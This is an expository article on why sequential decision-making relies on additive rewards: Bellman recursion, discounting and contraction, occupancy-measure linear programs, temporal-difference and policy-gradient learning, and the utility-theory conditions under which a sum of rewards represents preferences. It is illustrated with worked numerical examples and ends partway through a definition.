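# Additive Rewards in Sequential Decision-Making: Why Algorithms Rely on Them and What Fails Without Them

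## What does it mean for value to be additive?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices in a row, and each choice affects both what the agent receives now and what it can do later. A shop manager who reorders stock every week faces such a problem, as do a chess program and a household that decides each year how much to save. Operations researchers, economists and computer scientists study these problems with much the same mathematics. Most of that mathematics assumes that value is additive, which means that every step yields a number, called the reward, and the value of a whole sequence of events is the sum of those numbers.

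The assumption fits some problems exactly, such as golf, where the score for a round is the sum of the strokes. It fits others badly, such as the strength of a chain, which depends on the weakest link rather than the sum of the links. The assumption also matters for computation. The standard way to find the best course of action is backward recursion, which settles the last decision first and works towards the start, and additivity usually makes this possible.

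### The model and its vocabulary

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards received along the way. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier affects what happens next.

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the field in which programs learn to act from rewards), Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The model has two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Searching drains the battery with some fixed probability. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can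 and −3 if it runs flat and needs a rescue.

Sutton and Barto regard the Markov restriction as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery wore out a little with each recharge, "low" would no longer be a good enough description, and the modeller would have to add the number of past recharges. In principle, the modeller can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters, but the size of the resulting augmented state is a problem.

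A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has seen. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a stationary policy because it depends only on the current state. "Do the same, but just wait during the last hour of the shift" is a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and the time. "Give up searching after the third rescue" is neither, since it requires memory of past rescues. Sutton and Barto define a policy as a mapping from states alone, while *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) allows it to depend on everything that has happened so far. The wider definition is more useful here because it lets us ask whether memory helps.

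Once the agent follows a policy, chance determines the trajectory, which is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. For example, the robot might search while its battery is high and find two cans, recharge when the battery is low and get nothing, then search with a high battery again and find one can. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the first state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action, the probability that the action leads to the next state, and the probability of the reward. The agent can change only the policy's part of that product, so it chooses among probability distributions over trajectories and can't pick a trajectory directly.

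The horizon is the number of steps before the process ends, three in the robot's case. The total reward, written W, is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

W = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the horizon. The robot's total is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

Some processes, such as running a thermostat or a power grid, have no last step. If such a process gives a reward of 1 per step forever, its total reward is infinite, and that total is useless for comparing policies. The common remedy is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the robot's three steps are worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.81, and the endless stream of 1s is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Sutton and Barto call γ the discount rate, a term that means something else in economics. Another remedy is the mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step, which is 1 for the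 endless stream of 1s. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) lists the mean payoff next to the total reward among the standard objectives.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a single definition of "cumulative sum" that covers the plain total, the discounted total and the average. In all three, each reward is counted once, with a weight that does not depend on the size of the other rewards. An agent whose value is additive ranks policies by the expected total reward E[W], discounted or not, which is the average of W over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

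### Expected utility

An additive value sums the rewards along each trajectory, then averages those sums across trajectories. The averaging step has its own theory, which is much older than the Markov decision process.

Suppose someone can choose between 49 for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. The toss is worth 50 on average, but plenty of people would still take the 49. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the standard explanation in 1738, which is that an extra unit of money is worth less to a person who already has a lot of it. Worth in this sense is called utility, and it is expressed by a curved function such as U(x) = √x. With this function, the certain 49 has utility 7 and the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the 49. It would prefer any sure amount above 25 to the toss, because √25 = 5. The sure amount that the agent values exactly as much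 as the gamble, here 25, is called the certainty equivalent.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern later showed that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. In a sequential problem, the outcome of a gamble is a whole trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the theorem by itself allows a separate utility for every trajectory, which need not be related to the steps that make up the trajectory. Expected total reward is the special case in which the utility of a trajectory equals the sum of its rewards.

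### Two ways to depart from the sum

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, divide a sequential decision problem into three parts: how trajectories arise, how each trajectory gets its value, and how the agent reduces the distribution of values to a single number for the policy. The Markov decision process specifies the first. Either of the other two can make value non-additive, and it helps to distinguish cases where the total is all the agent needs to know about a trajectory from cases where the total is not enough.

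A commuter can go by road or by rail. Minutes add up over the legs of a journey, so their sum is the right score for one trip. The road always takes 50 minutes. The railway takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 100 minutes on the tenth, which averages 46. A commuter who wants to minimize travel time over many trips goes by rail. One with an exam in an hour reasonably goes by road, which always gets them there on time. Both commuters face the same rewards and the same totals, but they evaluate the distribution of the total differently.

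Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, describe two broad classes of such objectives. One is the utility of the total, E[U(W)], where U is an increasing function. An agent that maximises E[√W], for example, avoids risk in the total, as the person with the 49 did. The exponential is another example of U, and it has computational properties that other curved functions lack. The other class reweights the distribution so that some parts of it count for more. Its best-known member is the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. At the 10 per cent level it averages the worst tenth, which for the commuter is 50 minutes by road and 100 by rail.

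A third possibility is that a cautious commuter might minimise the average plus some penalty for variance, which is zero for the road and 324 for the railway (a standard deviation of 18 minutes). This objective is not a utility of the total, because the variance of W equals E[W²] − (E[W])², and the second term squares an average taken over all trajectories. No score that depends on a single trip can average out to the variance, since the contribution of a 100-minute trip depends on how long the trips on other days tend to be.

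In the other kind of departure, the sum is wrong even for a single trajectory. When data crosses a network over several links, the slowest link limits the speed of the whole path. Two successive links of 55 megabits per second carry 55, while a link of 100 followed by a link of 10 carries 10, although the bandwidths add up to 110 in both cases. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, use network routing as an example of a weakest-link problem, in which the agent tries to make the minimum as high as possible. They also give an example in which the maximum matters. A landing spacecraft should limit its top speed to avoid excessive heating, and its speed at other moments hardly matters for that purpose. The objective for their simulated lander is the usual sum of rewards minus a penalty proportional to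 its highest speed.

Other quantities combine by multiplication. Savings that grow by 50 per cent in one year and shrink by 50 per cent in the next end at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original amount, even though the two percentages sum to zero.

Rewards can also depend on what came before. Most people value a curry in the evening less if they had one at lunch. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an abstract version, in which an agent can enter and leave a middle state by two routes each, and the way out it prefers may depend on the way it came in. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow this preference, but a single fixed reward for each step cannot express it unless the modeller enlarges the middle state to include the agent's route there. The modeller's choice of what to include in the state therefore partly determines whether a reward "depends on the past".

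The line between the two kinds is not perfectly firm, because mathematically one could call √W the value of a trajectory and say that this value is no longer a sum. Rosas and colleagues make this point in general form: an agent can apply the curve U to each trajectory and then take an ordinary average, or leave the trajectory's value alone and replace the average with a certainty equivalent, and both procedures rank all policies in the same order. A more robust test is whether two trajectories with the same total are interchangeable. They are for the commuter, to whom it doesn't matter how the legs divide up forty minutes, but not for the network, as the two paths with a sum of 110 show.

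The test also separates two meanings of "risk", which are variation in the total across trajectories and variation in the gains within a single trajectory. The Sharpe ratio, a common yardstick for investments, divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains, and Nägele and colleagues compute it from the successive gains within one trajectory. Consider an investment that always pays 1 in the first year and 3 in the second. Its total is always 4, so the variance of the total is zero, and an agent concerned only with the total faces no risk. But its Sharpe ratio is lower than that of an investment that pays 2 in each year, because its gains vary from year to year. The variance of the total depends on each trajectory only through the sum of its gains, whereas the Sharpe ratio also depends on how that sum is spread over the years.

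The mean reward per step is not always an additive objective. If every trajectory has the same number of steps, maximising the mean also maximises the total, because the two differ only by a constant factor. But if the agent can influence when the process stops, trajectories with the same total can have different means. For example, a total reward of 3 gives a mean of 3 if it is earned in one step and a mean of 1 if it is earned over three. Nägele and colleagues therefore include the mean in their list of non-cumulative objectives.

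### A two-stage example

A Markov decision process with a horizon of 2 can show the difference between an additive value and a utility of the total. In the first stage, the agent makes no decision and receives 0 or 96, each with probability ½. Either way, it moves to the same state, where it chooses between a sure payment of 4 and an even gamble that pays 10 or 0. The rewards are amounts of money, and the total is their sum.

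| First payment | Choice in the second stage | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sure 4 | 4 |
| 0 | gamble | 0 or 10 |
| 96 | sure 4 | 100 |
| 96 | gamble | 96 or 106 |

The value 96 keeps the arithmetic easy, since 4 and 100 both have whole square roots. More importantly, the second-stage state does not record the first payment. The options, probabilities and rewards are the same after 0 as after 96, so the Markov restriction holds and the state is enough to predict what will happen. A deterministic Markov policy can only take the sure 4 every time or gamble every time. A deterministic policy that remembers the first payment can also gamble only after the 96 or only after the 0.

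## Why does adding rewards make an optimal policy cheap to compute?

In the 0-or-96 example, an agent that maximises the expected total can ignore the first payment when choosing whether to gamble. Whether it holds 0 or 96, gambling adds 5 on average and the sure payment adds 4, so it gambles. The first payment averages 48, so the whole problem is worth 48 + 5 = 53. Comparing all four deterministic policies gives the same answer. Always gambling is worth 53, each policy that gambles after only one of the two possible first payments is worth 52.5, and always taking the sure payment is worth 52.

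The choice of method hardly matters with four policies, but it makes an enormous difference in larger problems, which led the mathematician Richard Bellman to dynamic programming in the early 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called listing all policies the classical approach and objected that it demands too much information, since one only needs to know what to do now, given the current state, rather than fix a complete sequence of decisions in advance. He based his alternative on the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and decisions are, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results.

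Bellman offered the principle of optimality as an intuition. For an expected total reward, a few lines of algebra prove it and show which properties of the sum it relies on.

### From the expected total to the Bellman equation

Suppose the agent has reached step t of T and has seen the history h_t, which includes the current state s. Its expected total is

E[W | h_t] = (r₁ + … + r_{t−1}) + E[r_t + … + r_T | h_t]

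The bracket holds the rewards the agent has already received. Their sum is the same whatever the agent does next, and adding the same number to two continuations cannot change which is better. The agent can therefore ignore the bracket and maximise the rest.

What is left splits into the next reward and everything after it:

E[r_t + … + r_T | h_t] = E[r_t | h_t] + E[ E[r_{t+1} + … + r_T | h_{t+1}] | h_t ]

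This line relies on two properties of expectations. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and an expectation can be taken one stage at a time, which probabilists call the tower property. The inner expectation averages over everything that can happen after the next state is known, and the outer one averages those results over the possible next states. According to the teaching project QuantEcon, economists use the tower property to value a firm as today's profit plus the discounted expectation of its value tomorrow.

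Now let V_{t+1}(s′) be the best expected total that the agent can obtain from step t + 1 onwards, starting in state s′. The inner expectation can never exceed V_{t+1}(s′). The outer expectation weights the inner ones by probabilities, which are never negative, so a better continuation in one state never makes the whole worse. The agent should therefore plan on the best continuation in every state it might reach, and only the current action remains to be chosen. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, then

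V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V_{T+1} is zero in every state. The equation then gives V_T, V_T gives V_{T−1}, and so on back to the start.

Some sensible-looking objectives lack the guarantee about better continuations. One example is the mean minus the variance. If two equally likely branches both give a reward of 0, raising one of them to 10 lifts the mean to 5 and the variance to 25, so the objective falls from 0 to −20. Rosas and colleagues need this guarantee only for choosing actions. To compute the value of a fixed policy, they need only the properties that split the expectation into stages.

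We can illustrate the recursion with the can-collecting robot and some invented numbers. Searching with a high battery yields 2 cans on average and leaves the battery high or low with equal probability. When the robot searches with a low battery, half the time it finds 2 cans and the battery stays low, and half the time it runs flat, which gives a reward of −3 and ends with the battery recharged. Waiting yields 0.8 cans on average and leaves the battery unchanged. Recharging yields no cans and makes the battery high.

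| Steps left | High: search | High: wait | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Each entry is the expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. For example, with two steps left and a low battery, recharging earns 0 now plus the 2 that a high battery is worth with one step left. The robot should always search when the battery is high. When the battery is low, the robot should recharge, except at the last step, when it should wait because a high battery is no longer useful.

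Marthe and colleagues use the usual notation Q(s, a) for such an entry. They also distinguish planning from policy evaluation. Planning takes the best entry in each state, as in the table, while policy evaluation takes the entry for the action a given policy prescribes. Both use the same backward pass.

### What the sum keeps out of the state

In Bellman's general formulation, the return is a function of the final state rather than a sum of rewards. Almost any objective fits this form if the state records enough of the past. A total reward fits if the state includes a running total, but because rewards are added, an optimal policy can be computed without tracking that total.

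One of Bellman's own examples shows this. An investor has a quantity x and splits it into y and x − y. The two parts yield returns g(y) and h(x − y) and shrink to ay and b(x − y), where a and b are fractions between 0 and 1. The investor then splits what remains, and so on indefinitely. If f(x) is the best total return obtainable from x, then

f(x) = max over y of [ g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y)) ]

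The state is the quantity still available for investment, and the returns collected so far do not appear in the equation. Another of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a fragile machine that may break for good each time it digs. The best rule is to dig in the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. That ratio depends on how much gold the mine still holds, and gold already mined does not affect where to dig next.

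A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, deterministic Markov policies, because each policy picks one of 4 actions for each of the 100 combinations of state and time. Backward recursion finds an optimal one with about 4,000 multiplications. At each step, it multiplies one probability by one value for each of the 400 combinations of state, action and next state. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of multiplications but squares the number of policies.

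The recursion saves so much computation because many sequences of states end in the same state. By the tenth step, the process may have followed any of 10^10 sequences, but they end in only 10 states. All the sequences that end in the same state leave the agent with the same remaining problem, so the recursion solves it once. If the running total of rewards mattered, the agent would have to solve separate problems for sequences with different totals, even when they ended in the same state.

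The recursion takes little computation for the number of states it covers, but that number can be enormous. A warehouse with ten products and ten possible stock levels for each has 10^10 states. Additive rewards don't reduce that number, but they do avoid increasing it, because the state doesn't have to include a record of the rewards already received.

### Why memory does not help

In the Bellman equation, the best action depends only on the state and the time, so a Markov policy is optimal even among policies that remember the whole history. The search can therefore be limited to Markov policies, which are far fewer. In the problem with 10 states, a policy that remembers past states could choose a different action after each of the 10^10 state sequences possible by the tenth step.

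Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved the stronger result that any policy with memory, optimal or not, has a Markov counterpart. At each time, the counterpart has the same probability as the original policy of being in any given state and taking any given action there. It may have to choose actions at random.

At each time and state, the Markov counterpart picks its action at random, choosing each action as often as the original policy does there, averaged over all the pasts that lead to that state. Both policies start in the same state and take each first action with the same probability. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so both policies reach each state at the second step with the same probability. By construction, they again take each action equally often there, and the same argument applies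 to every later step.

The expected total is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, and each expected reward depends only on how likely each state-action pair is at that step. The two policies therefore have the same additive value. *Markov Strategies in Dynamic Programming* extends this conclusion to processes with a countably infinite set of states, showing that Markov policies can approach the same best value as policies of any kind, as long as the expected total of the positive rewards is finite.

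In the 0-or-96 example, consider the policy that gambles only after the 96. It gambles half the time, so its Markov counterpart gambles with probability 1/2, whatever the first payment was. Both policies have an expected total of 52.5, so an agent that cares only about the expected total has no reason to distinguish them. But the original policy never ends with less than 4, while its counterpart ends with nothing in one run out of eight. That difference may matter to an agent that cares about the distribution of totals, and then Derman and Strauch's construction does not show that the agent can do as well without memory.

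### Processes without a last step

Backward recursion starts at the last step, but a process that never ends has no last step. Discounting solves this problem. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied the discounted case with finitely many states and actions, and called the undiscounted case substantially more difficult.

One justification for the discount factor is that it can represent a probability of survival. *Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a machine that produces a dollar's worth of goods each day and may break down at the end of any day. If the machine survives each day with probability γ, tomorrow's dollar has an expected value of γ dollars today. The discounted total of an endless process then equals the expected undiscounted total of a process that stops at a random time.

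With a discount factor, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes an update that turns any guess f about the values of the states into a new guess Tf:

(Tf)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) f(s′) ]

In 1965 David Blackwell showed that two properties of such an update are enough to make repeated updating work. The first is monotonicity, which again means that better continuations never hurt. If f is at least as high as g in every state, then Tf is at least as high as Tg. The second is that adding a constant c to the guess in every state adds only γc to the result.

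Suppose two guesses f and g differ by at most d in any state. Then f is at most g + d, so by monotonicity Tf is at most T(g + d), which equals Tg + γd. The same argument works with f and g exchanged, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd. An update that shrinks every gap in this way is called a contraction. If f and g were both solutions, the update would change neither of them, so the gap between them could not shrink and would have to be zero. There is therefore exactly one solution, and repeated updates from any bounded guess approach it.

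The simplest case is the endless stream of 1s. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, the updates produce 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching the true value of 10. After 44 updates the error is below 1 per cent of its original size. In practice the true value is unknown, but *Infinite horizon MDPs* uses the contraction to derive a stopping rule. If one more update would change no state's value by more than 0.01, the current values are within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 of the optimal ones. Without discounting, the contraction disappears, because adding c to a guess adds the full c to the result. In an endless process, adding the same constant to every state's value in a solution of the undiscounted equation then gives another solution.

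The solution does not depend on time, so the best action depends only on the state. This is because the problem from tomorrow onwards is a copy of today's problem with every reward multiplied by γ, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Furukawa, in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, credits Blackwell with proving that a stationary policy is optimal when the number of actions is finite. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, there is always a better action, and the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but never reach it.

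Gimbert, in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, calls the existence of optimal policies of this kind the key to several polynomial-time algorithms. Such a policy is also easy to evaluate. With 10 states, its value is the solution of 10 linear equations in 10 unknowns. Bellman had already suggested working with policies directly by guessing one, computing its value, and using that value in the equation to find a better policy. Because a better continuation never lowers the value, each round's values are at least as high as the previous round's.

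Discounting also reduces the computation needed for very long finite horizons. Ordinary backward recursion takes ten times as long for 10,000 steps as for 1,000. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (final revision 1989) gives an approximation method whose running time grows with the logarithm of the horizon, at least when the rewards and probabilities do not change over time. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 then adds only a third to the running time. The running time is also proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the method loses its advantage as γ approaches 1.

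The contraction argument assumes that values are bounded. *Infinite horizon MDPs* describes a process in which every reward is zero and the state, a positive number s, grows to s/γ at each step. The true value is zero everywhere, but any multiple of s also satisfies the Bellman equation. For example, V(s) = 5s works because γ × 5s/γ = 5s. Of these solutions, only the true one is bounded.

When states are continuous, taking the maximum over actions can produce a function that is not Borel measurable, the standard requirement in probability theory, even if the rewards are. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, therefore assumes that the update keeps functions within a suitable class and that the agent can select its actions by an equally regular rule. Under these assumptions, the contraction proof works almost as it does for finitely many states, where both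 assumptions hold automatically.

### A linear program

Additive value allows another method that does not compute the states' values step by step. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counted as γ^{t−1}. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. Each visit to a pair contributes r(s, a) on average, so the policy's expected discounted total is

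Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The expression is linear in x: moving a visit from one action to another changes the value by a fixed amount, no matter what the other visits are.

Not every list of numbers x is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to a state must equal the arrivals there. If ρ(s′) is the probability that the process starts in s′, then

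Σ x(s′, a) over all a = ρ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) over all s and a

Derman and Strauch's proof uses the same balance of arrivals, one step at a time. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and the policy is easy to recover. In state s, it takes each action with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. (In states that it never visits, it can do anything.)

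Finding the best policy now means maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. This is a linear program, which general-purpose algorithms can solve efficiently. A discounted problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknowns and 10 equations. *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) gives a linear programming procedure that finds optimal policies over the entire range of the discount factor, which is useful when the right factor is uncertain.

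The expected value of any score for whole trajectories is linear in the probabilities of those trajectories, whether or not the score is additive. Rosas and colleagues write this expectation as a pairing of two lists, one of returns and one of probabilities. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, each list has 40^10 entries, or about 10^16, one for each possible sequence of states and actions. If the score is additive, the agent needs only 400 probabilities, one for each state-action pair at each step.

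In the second stage of the 0-or-96 example, the occupancy measure consists of two numbers, the probabilities of taking the sure payment and of gambling. They add up to 1, and the value is 48 + 4x(sure) + 5x(gamble). The value rises linearly from 52 to 53 as the probability of gambling goes from 0 to 1, so the best policy is at an endpoint, always gambling. Both policies with memory have the same occupancy measure as the policy that tosses a coin, with probability 1/2 on each action. The occupancy measure does not show which first payment came before the gamble, so an objective that depends on this connection cannot be computed from the occupancy measure alone. Some other objectives are nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, and those need other methods.

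The linear program also makes it easy to add constraints. A limit on how often the robot may recharge, on average, is one more linear constraint. The best policy may then have to randomise, for example by recharging with a probability of 70 per cent when the battery is low. Derman and Strauch had in mind constrained problems of this kind that use long-run averages.

### Learning from samples

Both backward recursion and the linear program require the probabilities and expected rewards. A learning agent often doesn't know them and has to rely on the states and rewards it observes. Adding rewards also helps here, because it lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the trajectory to end.

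The total from any state equals the next reward plus the total from the next state. If the agent has an estimate V for each state, it therefore has two forecasts of the same quantity: V(s), which it made before the step, and r + γV(s′), which it can make after the step. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the earlier forecast towards the later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a small step size and the bracket is the one-step error. The rail commuter, for instance, expects a journey of 46 minutes. After 10 minutes they reach the platform and see whether the train is on time. On nine days out of ten, another 30 minutes remain, so the new forecast is 40 and the error is −6. On the tenth day, 90 minutes remain and the error is +54. These errors average to zero, as they should, because 46 was right. A commuter who started out with an estimate of 40 would have an average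 error of +6 and would gradually correct it, without ever having to time a whole journey.

Without discounting, the one-step errors along a trajectory add up to the actual total reward minus the first forecast. The intermediate forecasts cancel because each is added in one step's error and subtracted in the next. This cancellation depends on the rewards being added, and it makes one-step corrections consistent with learning from complete trajectories.

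Q-learning uses the same idea to find good actions. It keeps an estimate for each entry in a table like the robot's and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent observes only one next state on each visit, but over many visits r + γ max Q(s′, a′) averages out to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q. This works because the right-hand side is the expectation of a quantity that the agent can compute from a single observation. This is also why the method stores a value for each action. In the equation for V, the maximum is outside the expectation, so the agent would have to know the average result of every action before it could tell which was best.

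Policy-gradient methods take a different approach. They describe the policy π by adjustable parameters and estimate how the expected total would change with each of them. The basic formula is

gradient of E[W] = E[ Σ W × gradient of log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where the sum runs over the steps t. The formula makes an action more likely in proportion to the total of the trajectories in which it occurred. Taken literally, it credits an action at step 8 with rewards from step 3, which the action cannot have affected. Those rewards only add noise. When the agent chooses its action at step t, every earlier reward is a constant, and the gradient of log π averages to zero over the possible actions, because their probabilities always sum to 1. The product of the two therefore averages to zero as well. Since W is a sum, the agent can remove the earlier rewards term by term and multiply each gradient by only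 the rewards from step t onwards.

The 0-or-96 example shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent currently gambles with probability ½ and its single parameter is the logarithm of the odds of gambling. The true gradient is 0.25. The estimate from one run is half the total if the agent gambled and minus half the total if it did not. This estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 35.6, almost all of it due to the first payment. Leaving the first payment out of the estimate reduces the standard deviation to about 2.9, so the agent needs roughly 1/155 as many runs for the same accuracy. An agent that maximises E[√W] can also use the basic formula, with √W in place of W, but it can't remove the first payment in this way because √(r₁ + r₂) does not split into a past term and a future term.

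## Which preferences does a sum of rewards represent?

Adding rewards makes computation easier, but that is no evidence that anyone's preferences are additive. In their survey of economic models of growth and saving, Becker and Boyd write that additive utility dominated the field because it simplified the mathematics, and that economists set aside whether it was plausible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly think that rewards became established in reinforcement learning more because they make computation easier than because of the range of goals they can express.

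Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If he is right, an additive model can represent any goal. One way to test the hypothesis is to work out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a sum of rewards to represent them.

### Utility without a sum

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions, where A, B and C are gambles:

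- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

Independence implies that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. We can choose the function's zero and unit freely, as with a temperature scale, but the agent's preferences determine everything else about it.

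When the outcomes are trajectories, the four conditions allow any function from trajectories to real numbers, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows how to write any such function as a sum, by defining the reward for a transition t after a history h as the utility it adds, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t means h followed by t. Along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole. But these rewards depend on the past. For an agent with utility √W, a payment of 4 adds 2 if the agent has nothing so far, and only about 0.2 if it already has 96. So requiring value to be a sum rules out no further preferences unless each transition must have the same reward whatever came before it. A reward that meets this restriction is a Markov reward.

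### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a condition they call memorylessness, under which the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be gambles over what happens from s onwards. The agent prefers τ followed by L to τ followed by M exactly when it prefers L to M.

With this condition, the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ has to take the form

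u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0

where the empty trajectory has utility 0. Each transition has two fixed numbers, a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) that scales everything after it.

To see why, consider scoring the gambles L that could follow a fixed transition t by either u(L) or u(t·L), the utility of L with t put in front. Both scores are expected utilities, because doing t and then tossing a coin is the same as tossing a coin between two trajectories that begin with t. By memorylessness, both scores rank the gambles in the same order. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two such scores can differ only in their zero and unit.

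This last step follows from comparing continuations with gambles between a good continuation x and a bad one y. By continuity, any z between them is as good as a gamble that gives x with some probability c and y otherwise. Both scores must then place z at the same fraction c of the way from y to x. One score is therefore a straight-line function of the other, and its slope m(t) is positive because both scores rank continuations in the same order. Setting L to the empty trajectory shows that the constant r(t) is the utility of t alone. The converse holds because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes a ranking.

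For three transitions, the formula gives r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. This is the plain total if every multiplier is 1 and the discounted total if every multiplier is γ. Exponential utility also has this form, with m(t) = exp(−ar) for a transition t with reward r.

The multipliers can also differ between transitions. Suppose a climber can take a steep route or a long one. The steep route is more fun, with a reward of 3 against 1, but has a 10 per cent risk of a fatal fall. If the model has no state for a dead climber, the modeller can represent the risk by setting m = 0.9 for the steep route and m = 1 for the long one. The steep route is better if the rest of the expedition is worth 10 (3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 against 1 + 10 = 11), but the long route is better if the rest is worth 30 (31 against 30). The choice of route therefore depends on the value of the rest of the expedition, but the route already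 taken does not affect how the climber ranks the remaining plans.

Backward recursion needs only this last property. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + m(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

and, as long as the values exist, some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. (In an endless process they may not exist, for instance if the multipliers are greater than 1.) A plain sum is therefore sufficient for step-by-step optimisation but not necessary.

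### What forces the multiplier to be 1

To get the plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose a coin, fair or not, selects one of two branches. On heads, the agent has a past τ₁ and then continues with L or M. On tails, it gets N or K. If the agent prefers "L on heads, N on tails" to "M on heads, K on tails", it must keep that preference when a different past τ₂ that ends in the same state replaces τ₁. The past therefore can't affect whether L or M is better, or how much the difference between them matters relative to the difference between N and K.

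The climber violates this condition. Suppose the climber can choose between two options. The first gives the rest of the expedition, worth 10, on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives going home, worth 0, on heads and a prize worth 9.5 on tails. The climber prefers the first option after the long route, when the expedition counts for 10, but the second after the steep route, when it counts for only 9.

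The proof that additivity forces m(t) = 1 starts from a trivial fact. With a fair coin, getting τ on heads and nothing on tails is exactly as good as getting nothing on heads and τ on tails. Now put t in front of whatever happens on heads. By additivity the agent is still indifferent, so

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ)

and hence m(t)u(τ) = u(τ). If any continuation has a utility other than 0, m(t) must be 1. If none does, the multiplier has no effect and might as well be 1.

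Strictly speaking, then, an agent that discounts violates additivity, because its multiplier is γ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has a single condition, temporal γ-indifference, that covers both cases. Each transition t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for all gambles A and B the agent is indifferent between two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

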